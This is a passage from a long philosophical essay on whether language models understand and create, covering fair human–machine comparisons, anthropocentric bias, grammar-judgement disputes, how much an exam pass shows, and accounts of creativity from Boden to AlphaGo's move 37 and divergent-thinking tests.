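Grzankowski and colleagues hold a cautious view they call modest inflationism. They treat the widespread habit of attributing mental states to language models as some evidence about what our words for those states cover, though science may overrule it. The view supports attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models, because philosophers have plausible, undemanding accounts of these states. On Jerry Fodor's account, for instance, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Claude's representation of preeclampsia meets at least some of Fodor's requirements, since suppressing it changed the model's suggestion. Grzankowski and colleagues advise much more caution about attributing consciousness, moral agency and imaginative creativity.

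People's habits of judgment are weak evidence even for this limited claim. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves mention that ELIZA misled some of its users, and interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games relied largely on style. The view is stronger when it relies on an explicit account of understanding and evidence that a model satisfies it.

Critics may then object that the claim has become trivial, because if "belief" means only what Fodor says it means, anything that satisfies his conditions has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that such a state would be a real mental state, though a leaner one than most human beliefs. This position is reasonable, but critics who think belief requires more will think it is about something other than belief.

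Neither their undemanding list nor their demanding one includes understanding. It would belong with belief if Hills is right, and with consciousness if understanding requires experience. So anyone who follows their advice and says a model understands why √2 is irrational has to say which account of understanding they are using.

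## Judging people and machines by the same standard

Anyone who has settled on an account of understanding still needs a fair way to compare people with machines. Anthropomorphism is the mistake of crediting a machine with human abilities too readily, as some of ELIZA's users did. Anthropocentric bias is the opposite mistake of overlooking an ability because the machine does not show it in a human way, or of holding the machine to a standard that people would not meet either.

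### Babies, chimpanzees and image classifiers

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced the same problem. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that they may know that things fall but have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants puppet shows instead, the infants stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one that rested on a surface, which suggests they expected the floating object to fall.

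Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers never start talking, but this may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. A research project therefore had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and teach him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying capacity.

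Firestone wants the same care in comparisons with machines. In one of his examples, an image classifier confidently labels a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". Nobody would call it that unprompted, but the classifier had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a few such labels, including "bagel" and "school bus", they picked the classifier's label more often than chance.

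Another difference between people and machines remained when the test was fair. Nine image classifiers performed at or near chance at learning to tell whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. People and machines chose between the same two answers, and the researchers had ruled out eyesight as an explanation. Firestone therefore thinks the difference is deep. The result concerns image networks from before 2020, so it doesn't show what language models can do now.

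### Obstacles for language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that every failure shows a lack of competence, when something else may have caused it.

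Asking a model a question directly can understate its ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told them to answer 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences, and this often gave better results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar case, in which a model without instruction tuning cannot answer in the required format when asked about someone's false belief, but may still give the right continuation a higher probability.

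A model may also need more computation than the test allows. In one experiment, researchers used a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They told it that someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and tested which object it would pick as too big. With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing but "glow sticks" after more rounds.

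One process inside a network can interfere with another. Nanda's small network had already learned a general method for clock arithmetic, but the answers it had memorised were still worsening its performance on new sums.

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a method unlike ours cannot be general. Nanda's network added numbers by treating them as rotations, which people don't do, and it got sums right that it hadn't seen in training. Critics can still object to a model's method, but they need to show where the method fails.

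The weak point in Millière and Rathkopf's account is the phrase "ideal conditions". They describe a dispute over puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. It seems fair to give a model a program that counts, since people can look back at the alphabet and count on their fingers. But a program that found the pattern would do the reasoning that the puzzles are meant to test. Researchers should also decide what help to allow before they see the results, because a defender who keeps adding help will probably find some version that the model passes.

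### The idealised human

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against measuring other minds by an exaggerated picture of our own, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. In this picture, people reason dispassionately, know their own motives and do not depend on their surroundings. Researchers who believed it sometimes tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers, overlooking how much the children might have relied on the familiar adult.

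Buckner applies this to the complaint that machines need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. If people take in about ten images a second, ten minutes with a new toy gives an infant

$$10 \times 60 \times 10 = 6{,}000$$

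views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner arrives at tens of thousands of training examples. That is generous, because most of those views are nearly identical, though networks do learn better from successive frames of video than from single pictures.

Buckner does not discuss language, where his reply would be much weaker. A child who heard 30,000 words a day would hear about 110 million in ten years. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 100,000 times as many words. This is a real difference in how people and models learn, but we cannot infer from it what a model lacks once it has learned.

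### Sentences inside sentences

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that anthropofabulation in grammar tests can involve demanding near-perfect accuracy from models while excusing people's mistakes as slips. A dispute about nested sentences shows how much test conditions can matter.

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are rusty", one clause sits inside another. "Holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four language models on sentences of this type in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). The models were nearly perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together. When only three words were added between them, such as "near the cabinet", the models did worse than random guessing. People did better on these longer sentences.

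In 2023 Andrew Lampinen, who had also led the study of content effects, pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given no examples. To match this, he put a few examples in the models' prompt. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any tested on people.

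The examples may have taught the models the task instead of revealing an ability they already had, but the same could be true of the training the people received. *Language Models as Models of Language* also reports Lampinen's finding that people were near chance when they first saw the hardest sentences, even after training. If learning during the test is allowed for people, it has to be allowed for models too. The original result was therefore poor evidence that people can handle nested sentences and models cannot, though the new one doesn't show that both handle them in the same way.

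### A quarrel about grammar

Unequal conditions can also make a model seem more capable than it is, and Evelina Leivada's group has accused Hu and others of allowing this. In a 2023 study in PNAS, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Leivada asked 80 people and three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models scored close to chance, tended to answer yes, and often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question.

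Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that asking whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests more than grammar. People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and a model might likewise follow the rules without knowing what "grammatically correct" means. For each sentence, they wrote a partner that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and checked which sentence a model assigned the higher probability. Two of the original models favoured the grammatical sentence nearly every time, except when the sentences had clauses nested in the middle, where people had scored only 47.1 per cent.

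Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this applied different standards to people and models and so overestimated the models. People had judged sentences one at a time, without a partner for comparison. If probability reveals whether a sentence is grammatical, they argued, there should be a cut-off that separates good sentences from bad ones. They used a sentence's surprisal,

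$$s = -\log p(\text{sentence}),$$

which is higher for less probable sentences. Even the best cut-off sorted only 60 per cent of the sentences correctly for one model and 58 per cent for the other.

The same model can produce both results. Suppose it gives four sentences these surprisals, which are invented for illustration.

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentence with common words | 20 | 25 |
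| Long sentence with rare words | 40 | 46 |

The model assigns lower surprisal to the grammatical sentence in both pairs, but no single cut-off sorts all four sentences correctly, because length and rare words also raise surprisal. We would therefore expect even a model that is sensitive to grammar to do poorly with a cut-off. Hu and colleagues' pairs are a better test of that sensitivity. But Leivada and colleagues are right that people were not asked to choose between two sentences, so the pairs cannot show that a model judges single sentences as well as people do.

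Hu and colleagues made the fairest comparison in this exchange by giving models the exact question people had seen, with the same two permitted answers. The two older models stayed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were not in the original study, did better than people. Leivada's group replied that the sentences were online by then, so the newer models might have been trained on them. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted some odd replies as correct, including a sentence about a meeting that happened to end in "C", the code for "correct". Under stricter marking, people did better than the two older models, but the newer models still did better than the older ones.

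The answer key is also open to dispute. Forty-three per cent of the people accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as ungrammatical. Hu and colleagues think speakers genuinely differ about such sentences. Goldberg, Rakshit and Hu later report that GPT-4o can agree with experts or ordinary speakers, depending on how the prompt frames the question. A model's accuracy may therefore depend partly on whose judgements it is told to predict.

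A comparison can be unfair even when people and models get the same questions. Morosi and colleagues used identical wording for both in their study of "if". They excluded people who got fewer than six of nine simple filler questions right, but describe no such screening for models. One small model, DistilBERT, got every critical question wrong and still counted towards the models' average. The researchers also marked strictly logical answers as errors when most people would read the sentence differently. This scoring makes sense for testing whether models interpret "if" as people do, but it would be unfair for testing whether they reason correctly.

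### Who is judging the news?

Loru and colleagues' study of news sources, also in PNAS, raises the question of whether a better score can be weaker evidence of understanding. The models did better than the people, but the researchers described the models' success as "epistemia", their term for an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces checking.

Gilestro complains that the researchers judged people much more gently than models, describing people's chance-level performance as a sign that non-experts rely on "different and less consistent indicators". The people also relied on style and on how easily a text read. Gilestro argues that if using such cues disqualifies a model, it should disqualify people too. He adds that experienced doctors recognise many illnesses by their similarity to past cases, and nobody dismisses this as mere statistics.

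He is right that the wording is uneven, but Loru and colleagues could give some good answers. One is that the models might have read the experts' ratings, which the researchers took from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings online.

Gilestro's figure of 85 to 97 per cent also covers only unreliable sources, so a program that called every source unreliable would score 100 per cent. To judge how informative a model's rating is, we also need to know how often it calls reliable sources unreliable. If it flags 90 per cent of unreliable sources and 10 per cent of reliable ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a source is unreliable by 9. If it instead flags 60 per cent of the reliable ones, a flag multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Gilestro reports that models were disproportionately likely to call right-leaning outlets unreliable, but that might reflect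 bias or real differences between the outlets.

Loru and colleagues could also say that we have plenty of other evidence that people can judge whom to trust, so one bad result should not make us conclude that they can't. That is reasonable, but these participants still did badly on this task. If someone wanted the experts' verdict on a well-known outlet, Loru and colleagues should recommend asking a model rather than the participants.

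### When a pass means less

Some critics think human exams are the wrong evidence for judging machines. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that an exam measures something real in people, but in AI it measures only performance on the exam itself. *Performance and Competence*, a blog post, reports a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When a person performs a sophisticated task, we can assume they can do many others, but Brooks thinks this inference fails for machines.

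An invented example shows when such different treatment is justified. Suppose 90 per cent of those who understand a subject pass an exam in it, whether they are people or machines. Of those who do not understand it, 5 per cent of people pass, but 60 per cent of machines do. A pass then multiplies the odds of understanding by

$$\frac{0.90}{0.05}=18 \quad\text{for a person and}\quad \frac{0.90}{0.60}=1.5 \quad\text{for a machine.}$$

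An examiner who began with even odds should now be about 95 per cent confident that the person understands, but only 60 per cent confident about the machine.

An examiner can apply the same rule to a person and a machine and reach different results, because a machine without understanding has more ways to pass. It may have seen the questions beforehand, which would be grounds for suspecting a student too, or it may have found a shortcut. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* mentions a system that did well on a test of inference because certain keywords happened to correlate with the right answers.

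But the 60 per cent has to come from evidence. If a critic simply assumes that machines without understanding pass 90 per cent of the time, the exam becomes worthless, because a pass then leaves the odds unchanged. Taken literally, the University of Sydney's claim amounts to this assumption, which also leads to Gilestro's mimicry trap.

In the invented example, a failure is also weaker evidence about the machine than about the person. It divides the person's odds of understanding by 9.5 and the machine's by only 4. Now suppose that an awkward answer format lowers the pass rate among machines that understand to 60 per cent. Machines without understanding would then pass just as often, so the examiner could learn nothing about a machine's understanding from its result.

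Repeating the same kind of exam closes the gap slowly, since even seven independent passes would multiply the odds that the machine understands by only about 17. It is better to make the exam harder to pass without understanding, by using new or altered problems, asking the model to apply what it has explained and, where examiners have access to its weights, checking the method behind its answers. If these changes cut the pass rate among machines without understanding from 60 per cent to 5, while 90 per cent of those with understanding still passed, a pass would be as strong evidence of understanding in a machine as it is in a person.

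Estimating that percentage is difficult because it requires machines that everyone agrees do not understand. Examiners can give the exam to a program that uses only keywords, or only the answer options, as Jones and Bergen used ELIZA as a baseline. If the program fails, its simple tricks are not enough to pass, but a large model may rely on better ones. Examiners can also track how often models that pass later fail when people rely on them for real work. No such record exists on the day a model is released, whereas teachers have generations of experience of what a pass in algebra predicts about a pupil.

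## Whether recombining old material can be creative

Exams usually ask for answers the examiner already has. A critic can accept that a language model gives such answers, and even that it understands them, but still insist that it will never produce anything new, because it only rearranges what people have written.

Psychologists generally call something creative if it is both new and valuable. This excludes a random string of letters, which has no value, and a copied sonnet, which isn't new. The definition doesn't specify to whom the thing must be new. Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A pupil who works out for herself why √2 is irrational is creative in the first sense, although Greek mathematicians proved it more than 2,000 years earlier.

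For a question about understanding, whether an idea was new to its maker matters more than whether it was new to history. If Darwin had published his theory of natural selection in 1845 and Wallace had never seen it, Wallace would have lost his place in history, but his thinking would have been the same. It is hard to tell whether an idea was new to a language model, because the idea may have appeared in its training text. Historical novelty is useful evidence that it was new to the model, since a model cannot have copied an idea that nobody had written down.

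### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also divided creativity into three kinds, which *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) sets out in her own words. Combinational creativity produces "unfamiliar combinations" of familiar ideas. Phillis Wheatley did this when she told the story of David and Goliath in the style of Pope. Exploratory creativity means searching a space of possibilities with fixed rules, as a composer does when writing another fugue. Transformational creativity changes the space by altering or dropping one of its rules.

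*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives non-Euclidean geometry and relativity as standard examples of transformation. Euclid assumed, in effect, that exactly one line through a given point runs parallel to a given line. Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently worked out what follows if there is more than one. Many theorems that had seemed certain turned out to depend on Euclid's assumption, including the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees.

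By Boden's definition, recombining old material is creative if the result is new and valuable. Most patented inventions, for example, combine existing technologies. A critic who denies that language models are creative must therefore argue either that they never make valuable combinations, which is hard to believe, or that they cannot transform a conceptual space. But even transformation starts from old material. Lobachevsky and Bolyai kept nearly all of Euclid's assumptions and changed one. Their work was remarkable because they saw which assumption to change and worked out consequences that others had dismissed as absurd.

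### Lovelace's objection

The doubt that machines can be creative is older than language models. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in his 1950 paper on the imitation game. He asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work had not just grown from a seed planted by teaching, which is the parity argument applied to creativity. He also considered a weaker version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated carelessly. He pointed out that if the creative part of such a surprise happens in the observer, the same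 is true when the surprise comes from a person or a book.

Surprise is too easy a test, since dice surprise us, and so does a long multiplication if we guess the answer first. A better reply to Lovelace comes from the end of Turing's paper, where he proposes building a machine that learns like a child and remarks that its teacher will often have little idea of what is going on inside it. Lovelace's objection assumes that people know how to order each thing the machine does, but the designers of a learning machine may know only how to order it to improve.

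### A move in Seoul

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, shows how different these two kinds of order can be. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate strong players, using about 30 million moves from 160,000 games. AlphaGo then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a match, it searched possible continuations, using one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win from the resulting positions.

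AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016, put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals thought sensible at that stage. The commentator Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, called the move creative and unique. Lee took unusually long to answer it and eventually lost the game. DeepMind's David Silver said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. A program that only imitated people would almost never have chosen it, but AlphaGo did because its search indicated that the move was good.

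Lee won the fourth game with the help of a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely as its own. If Lee's move counts as creative because it was unexpected and strong, AlphaGo's move qualifies for the same reasons.

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* treats move 37 as exploratory because it was legal and did not change the rules of Go. This classification is reasonable, but it depends on which rules define the space being explored. If they include the conventions of good play that students learn from their teachers, AlphaGo broke one, and the move begins to look like a small transformation.

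A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, so a critic could not attribute its success to them, as one could with AlphaGo and its 160,000 games. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules, started by playing at random, and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. During training it found standard corner sequences, which were new to it but which people had developed over centuries. It later played its own variations more often, and some of these were new to people too.

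AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that machines can only rearrange what people have made. It is weaker evidence about language models, which start by imitating people and therefore resemble the original AlphaGo more. Go also has an unambiguous test of value, because every game ends in a win or a loss. Mathematics problems with checkable answers have such a test too, but poems don't. DeepMind also chose the goal and described the board for both programs, and neither could have decided that a different game would be more interesting.

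### A ceiling of one quarter

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, thinks the way language models choose words puts a mathematical limit on their creativity. In an announcement by the University of South Australia (2025), he says that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that a language model "never will".

Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the argument with the sentence "The cat sat on the…". The word "mat" makes sense but is what everyone expects. "Growling cloud" would be unexpected but makes no sense. Cropley infers that as a model chooses more probable words, it becomes more effective and less novel, and he measures creativity by multiplying effectiveness by novelty. In the simplest formula that fits this description, a word with probability $p$ has effectiveness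 $p$ and novelty $1-p$, so its creativity is

$$C = p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The squared term can't be negative, so $C$ peaks at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. Cropley matches this figure to the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work.

The algebra is correct, but a word's probability doesn't measure its effectiveness. "The cat sat on the chessboard, and Grandfather declared a draw" makes sense, though few people would have predicted "chessboard". The word's probability is low because a cat can sit on many things. The same is true of Move 37, outside language. If its probability of one in 10,000 measured its effectiveness, its creativity would be about 0.0001, and it would rank among the worst moves of the match.

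The formula also gives strange results for anything longer than a word. As *On the Creativity of AI Agents* explains, a language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the successive pieces. Take a text of 100 words, each with a probability of one half, so that every word is as creative as the formula allows. The probability of the text is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} = 2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}.$$

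If we apply the formula to the whole text instead of its individual words, novelty is almost exactly 1 and effectiveness almost exactly 0, so creativity is practically 0. But nearly every sensible text of this length would get the same score, even a dull letter from a bank, because each is so improbable. Cropley could say that he meant the formula only for single words. But readers judge the whole poem or story, and they can find it effective however improbable it was. If they gave it 0.9 for both effectiveness and novelty, the product would be 0.81.

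The ceiling doesn't distinguish machines from people either. A language model can assign a probability to each word of a poem by Keats, and by this formula no word could score above 0.25. Cropley would presumably reply that novelty and effectiveness can rise together in a human writer, which is true, but he would then need evidence that they can't in a model. The formula only assumes this. Dolan mentions that Cropley simplifies by treating the relation between the two as a straight line, and considers only simple ways of choosing words. Training on ratings or checked answers weakens the argument further, because a word can then be probable for the model without being what a human reader would expect.

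Dolan also reports that Cropley cites studies placing model-written stories and solutions around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. This may be true of the models in those studies, but later models could do better or worse.

### Ten unrelated words

Most of the evidence about the creativity of language models comes from tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas. One of the simplest asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, according to which other words it tends to appear near, and scores the first seven valid words by

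$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{21}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos\theta_{ij}\bigr),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the lists for words $i$ and $j$, and 21 is the number of pairs. Unrelated words such as "rosemary" and "prickle" raise the score more than "shoes" and "soccer". People usually score between 50 and 100.

In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) compared models with 100,000 English-speaking people, half of them women, with equal numbers in five age groups. The main comparison used 500 lists from each model, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and four smaller open models. GPT-4 scored above the human average and Gemini Pro scored close to it, but the later GPT-4-turbo did worse than GPT-4. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several beat the human average, but none reached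 the average of the higher-scoring half of people.

This last comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers selected the better half of people using the same scores they then averaged, so that group includes some people who were lucky and would do worse on a second try. They did not select the better half of any model's lists. The gap is therefore probably smaller than it looks, though luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because the test gives fairly stable results for people.

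The models' lists were also repetitive. GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70 per cent of its lists and GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90 per cent, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent. Comparing 500 lists from one model with one list from each of 500 people exaggerates this difference, since a person who took the test 500 times might also favour certain words. But someone who asks the same model for ideas every day will still notice the repetition. When the researchers made GPT-4's word choices more random, it repeated itself less and its average score rose to 85.6, higher than 72 per cent of the human scores.

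That improvement points to a flaw in the test. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) had a program draw nouns at random from a large dictionary database. Using a different method of representing words, they found that no family of models beat the random lists at any setting. The program isn't creative, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model is. The test measures novelty but not value. It may still work for people, whose scores correlate with their results on other creativity tests, because they don't normally answer by picking random words from a dictionary.

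Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that every model scored higher when asked for different words than when asked just for ten words. This shows that the models were following the instruction rather than answering at random, which is a modest kind of competence.

In Nakajima and colleagues' own version, the words a model gives must differ from each other but must also all relate to a cue. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers for "unity" included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The smaller families of models often did best over the 539 cues, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and varied less. The researchers suspect that training models to give appropriate answers makes their answers less varied. However, some of the conflict between relevance and variety comes from the scoring, because words that are all close to "unity" cannot be very far from one another.

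Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, gave the original test to 35 more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-pro, and collected about 700 lists from each. Larger models tended to score higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. The fitted curve turns downwards at about 100 billion parameters, but a curve of this type has to turn down somewhere, and the researchers had to rely on estimates of the size of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. For GPT-5.4 the curve gives a score of roughly 75, compared with an average of 80.9 for 26,585 people, though it could be well off for any single model. The result suggests that adding parameters isn't a reliable way to raise this score, but we can't use it to judge how creative GPT-5.4 is, for the reason shown by the dictionary lists.

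*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviews research up to June 2026. Models beat the average person on divergent thinking in most independent comparisons, though the best people still did better in large samples. Some of the models' advantage also depended on how many ideas they produced, and a machine can easily produce many.

The models did worse at longer writing, which is a more natural test. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that haikus and film synopses written by people ranged over more distant ideas than those by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, a smaller open model. The people who wrote the haikus were probably more practised than average. In an earlier study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, model-written stories passed tests of creative writing 3 to 10 times less often than stories by professionals. Both studies tested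 models that are now old.

### Drawing from a few lines

*Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which 27 visual artists and 26 other people turned abstract fragments, such as a couple of lines and a dot, into pictures. For each of 12 fragments, they imagined several images, listed them and drew one.

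The machine was a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator rather than a language model. It starts with random dots and gradually removes the noise to match a written description. The researchers trained it further on the participants' drawings and gave it the same fragments. The description included one participant's idea in the guided condition, but only the basic instruction in the unguided condition.

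A separate group of 255 people then rated the pictures without knowing who or what had made them. Each person rated 120 of the 1,000 pictures on how much they liked each one and how vivid, original, beautiful and intriguing it was. The researchers combined these ratings into one creativity score. The last column shows how far each group fell below the artists.

| Picture by | Source of the idea | Gap to the artists |
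|---|---|---|
| Visual artists | The artist | – |
| Other people | The person drawing | 0.35 |
| Guided model | One of the human participants | 0.43 |
| Unguided model | The model alone | 0.83 |

The guided model scored close to ordinary people, and the difference was just short of statistical significance. Without the human idea, the model scored 0.40 points lower, a drop larger than the gap between artists and everyone else. In this experiment, the model's main weakness was generating ideas for what to draw.

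Rondini told Nautilus that when people leave such models to themselves, "there's really no autonomous imagination process". That fits the unguided model, but it had no opportunity to list several ideas and choose between them, as the people did. Stable Diffusion turns descriptions into pictures, and nobody designed it to think of the descriptions. A fairer comparison would pair an image generator with a language model that looked at the fragment, proposed a dozen ideas and picked one. None of the four groups worked like this, so we can learn little from the ranking about systems that combine the two.

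The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the pictures. Its ratings correlated only weakly with people's, from 0.13 for originality to 0.44 for beauty, and it rated the machine-made pictures much too highly. After it had seen examples with human ratings, the correlations rose to between 0.57 and 0.68. Creative people have to recognise which of their ideas are worth keeping, and on this evidence GPT-4o was a poor judge of drawings without such examples. Newer models may be better judges, but someone would have to repeat the test with them.

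### Whether a creator needs a purpose

Some philosophers conclude that creativity needs more than novelty and value. Geological processes make diamonds that are valuable and never quite alike, but nobody calls the Earth creative. Berys Gaut argued in 2010 that creativity requires a certain kind of agency, which involves a purpose, some understanding, judgement and the ability to evaluate what one is doing. On his account, neither a lucky accident nor a purely mechanical search is enough.

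*The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* accepts that current AI models may produce new and valuable things, but denies that the models have the agency needed for creativity. It also proposes that creativity requires curiosity, a motivation to find things out for the sake of knowing or understanding them, and holds that current models lack this too.

Even if these philosophers are right, models could still understand some things. Understanding is only one of Gaut's requirements, and a system could understand what it makes without having purposes of its own. A bored pupil who solves a hard problem because her teacher told her to may understand her solution completely. Her lack of interest affects how much credit she deserves for taking up the question. Similarly, the person who supplied the idea for a guided picture deserves credit for the idea, whatever Stable Diffusion did with it.

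The ability to evaluate does bear on understanding. If a pupil writes down twenty proofs and can't tell which one is correct, they don't understand the correct one. AlphaGo evaluated its own moves, at least in the narrow sense of estimating which would lead to a win, and it chose move 37 on that basis. It could not have explained the move to Lee, so it would fail Hills's test of understanding, but its choice was not just luck. The program that drew nouns from a dictionary did not evaluate its output at all.

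Zappulli's objection in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* concerns understanding more directly. He begins with a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text from the Warring States period. Huizi receives an enormous gourd from a king. He tries to use it as a water container, but it is too heavy to lift. He cuts it up for ladles, but they are too big to scoop with, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't make it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

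Huizi went through the uses for gourds that his culture had taught him and stopped when they ran out. Zappulli thinks Zhuangzi was creative because he saw the gourd differently. He argues that the world has a structure of its own, but that this structure doesn't force us to divide it up in one particular way, much as one inkblot can look like a bat to one person and a mask to another. He thinks Boden was wrong to treat creativity as an operation on ideas that one already has, which is roughly what language models do with tokens. He concludes that new ways of seeing require a living body that acts in the world and tries out different ways of grasping it.

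This is a little unfair to Boden, whose transformational creativity changes the framework that the old ideas belong to. The gourd is also a bad example for Zappulli's conclusion, because Zhuangzi solves the same kind of problem as carrying water in a swimming cap. GPT-4o did about as well as adults on new problems of this kind when researchers told it to evaluate each object first. It had no body, and its knowledge of swimming caps came from people who had worn them or written about them. Zappulli can reply that people had already divided the world into caps and water for it, but the model still had to find a use for the cap that its name doesn't suggest, which Huizi failed to do with the gourd.

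AlphaGo Zero is a harder case for Zappulli, since it developed its own ways of assessing positions without learning human categories of good and bad shape. He could answer that DeepMind had already divided up the program's world into a grid, two colours of stone and a rule for winning. That is true, and no Go program has had to notice by itself that something is a game. The open question is therefore whether a machine can find a useful way of dividing up a situation when nobody has done so for it, which is narrower than whether a machine can be creative without a body.

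If Zappulli is right that recombining old material can't be creative, machines lack part of understanding, because seeing which features of a thing matter is a large part of grasping how it works. His claim would need the same kind of evidence as other claims about understanding. A model that suggests floating on a large gourd may just have read the idea in the *Zhuangzi*. If the model understands the suggestion, it should withdraw it when told that the gourd is cracked down one side, and perhaps propose planting herbs in the gourd instead.

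## Whether scientific discovery needs more than statistical learning

Many critics who accept that language models can combine old ideas still think that the great scientific theories came from a kind of thinking that learning patterns from data cannot produce. Einstein had to find a new way to describe gravity, which was a bigger step than Zhuangzi took in finding a new use for a gourd.

### Explaining and predicting

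Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts, both linguists, and Jeffrey Watumull, who works in artificial intelligence, argued in the New York Times in March 2023 that machine learning can describe and predict but not explain. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that this one would not have fallen but for gravity. They also agree with the philosopher Karl Popper that good explanations are often improbable. The idea that mass bends space-time is much stranger than the idea that apples seek their natural place, but it explains far more about why they fall.

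The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted them very well but got the forces wrong, which is good evidence that prediction does not guarantee explanation. But Nanda's small network was also trained only to predict, and it learned a general method for clock arithmetic. The point about improbable theories depends on two meanings of "improbable". Someone writing about an apple may be unlikely to mention curved space-time, even though the theory is very probable given the evidence. A model trained only to imitate text is scored on how likely people are to write a sentence, but training on checked answers can reward a sentence that hardly anyone would write.

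Chomsky and his co-authors also argued that language models learn languages impossible for humans just as easily as possible human languages, so the models cannot explain why human languages are as they are. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small models on English and on versions of it scrambled by unnatural rules. The models learned real English more easily, so the claim was wrong about them, though this result doesn't amount to a theory of grammar.

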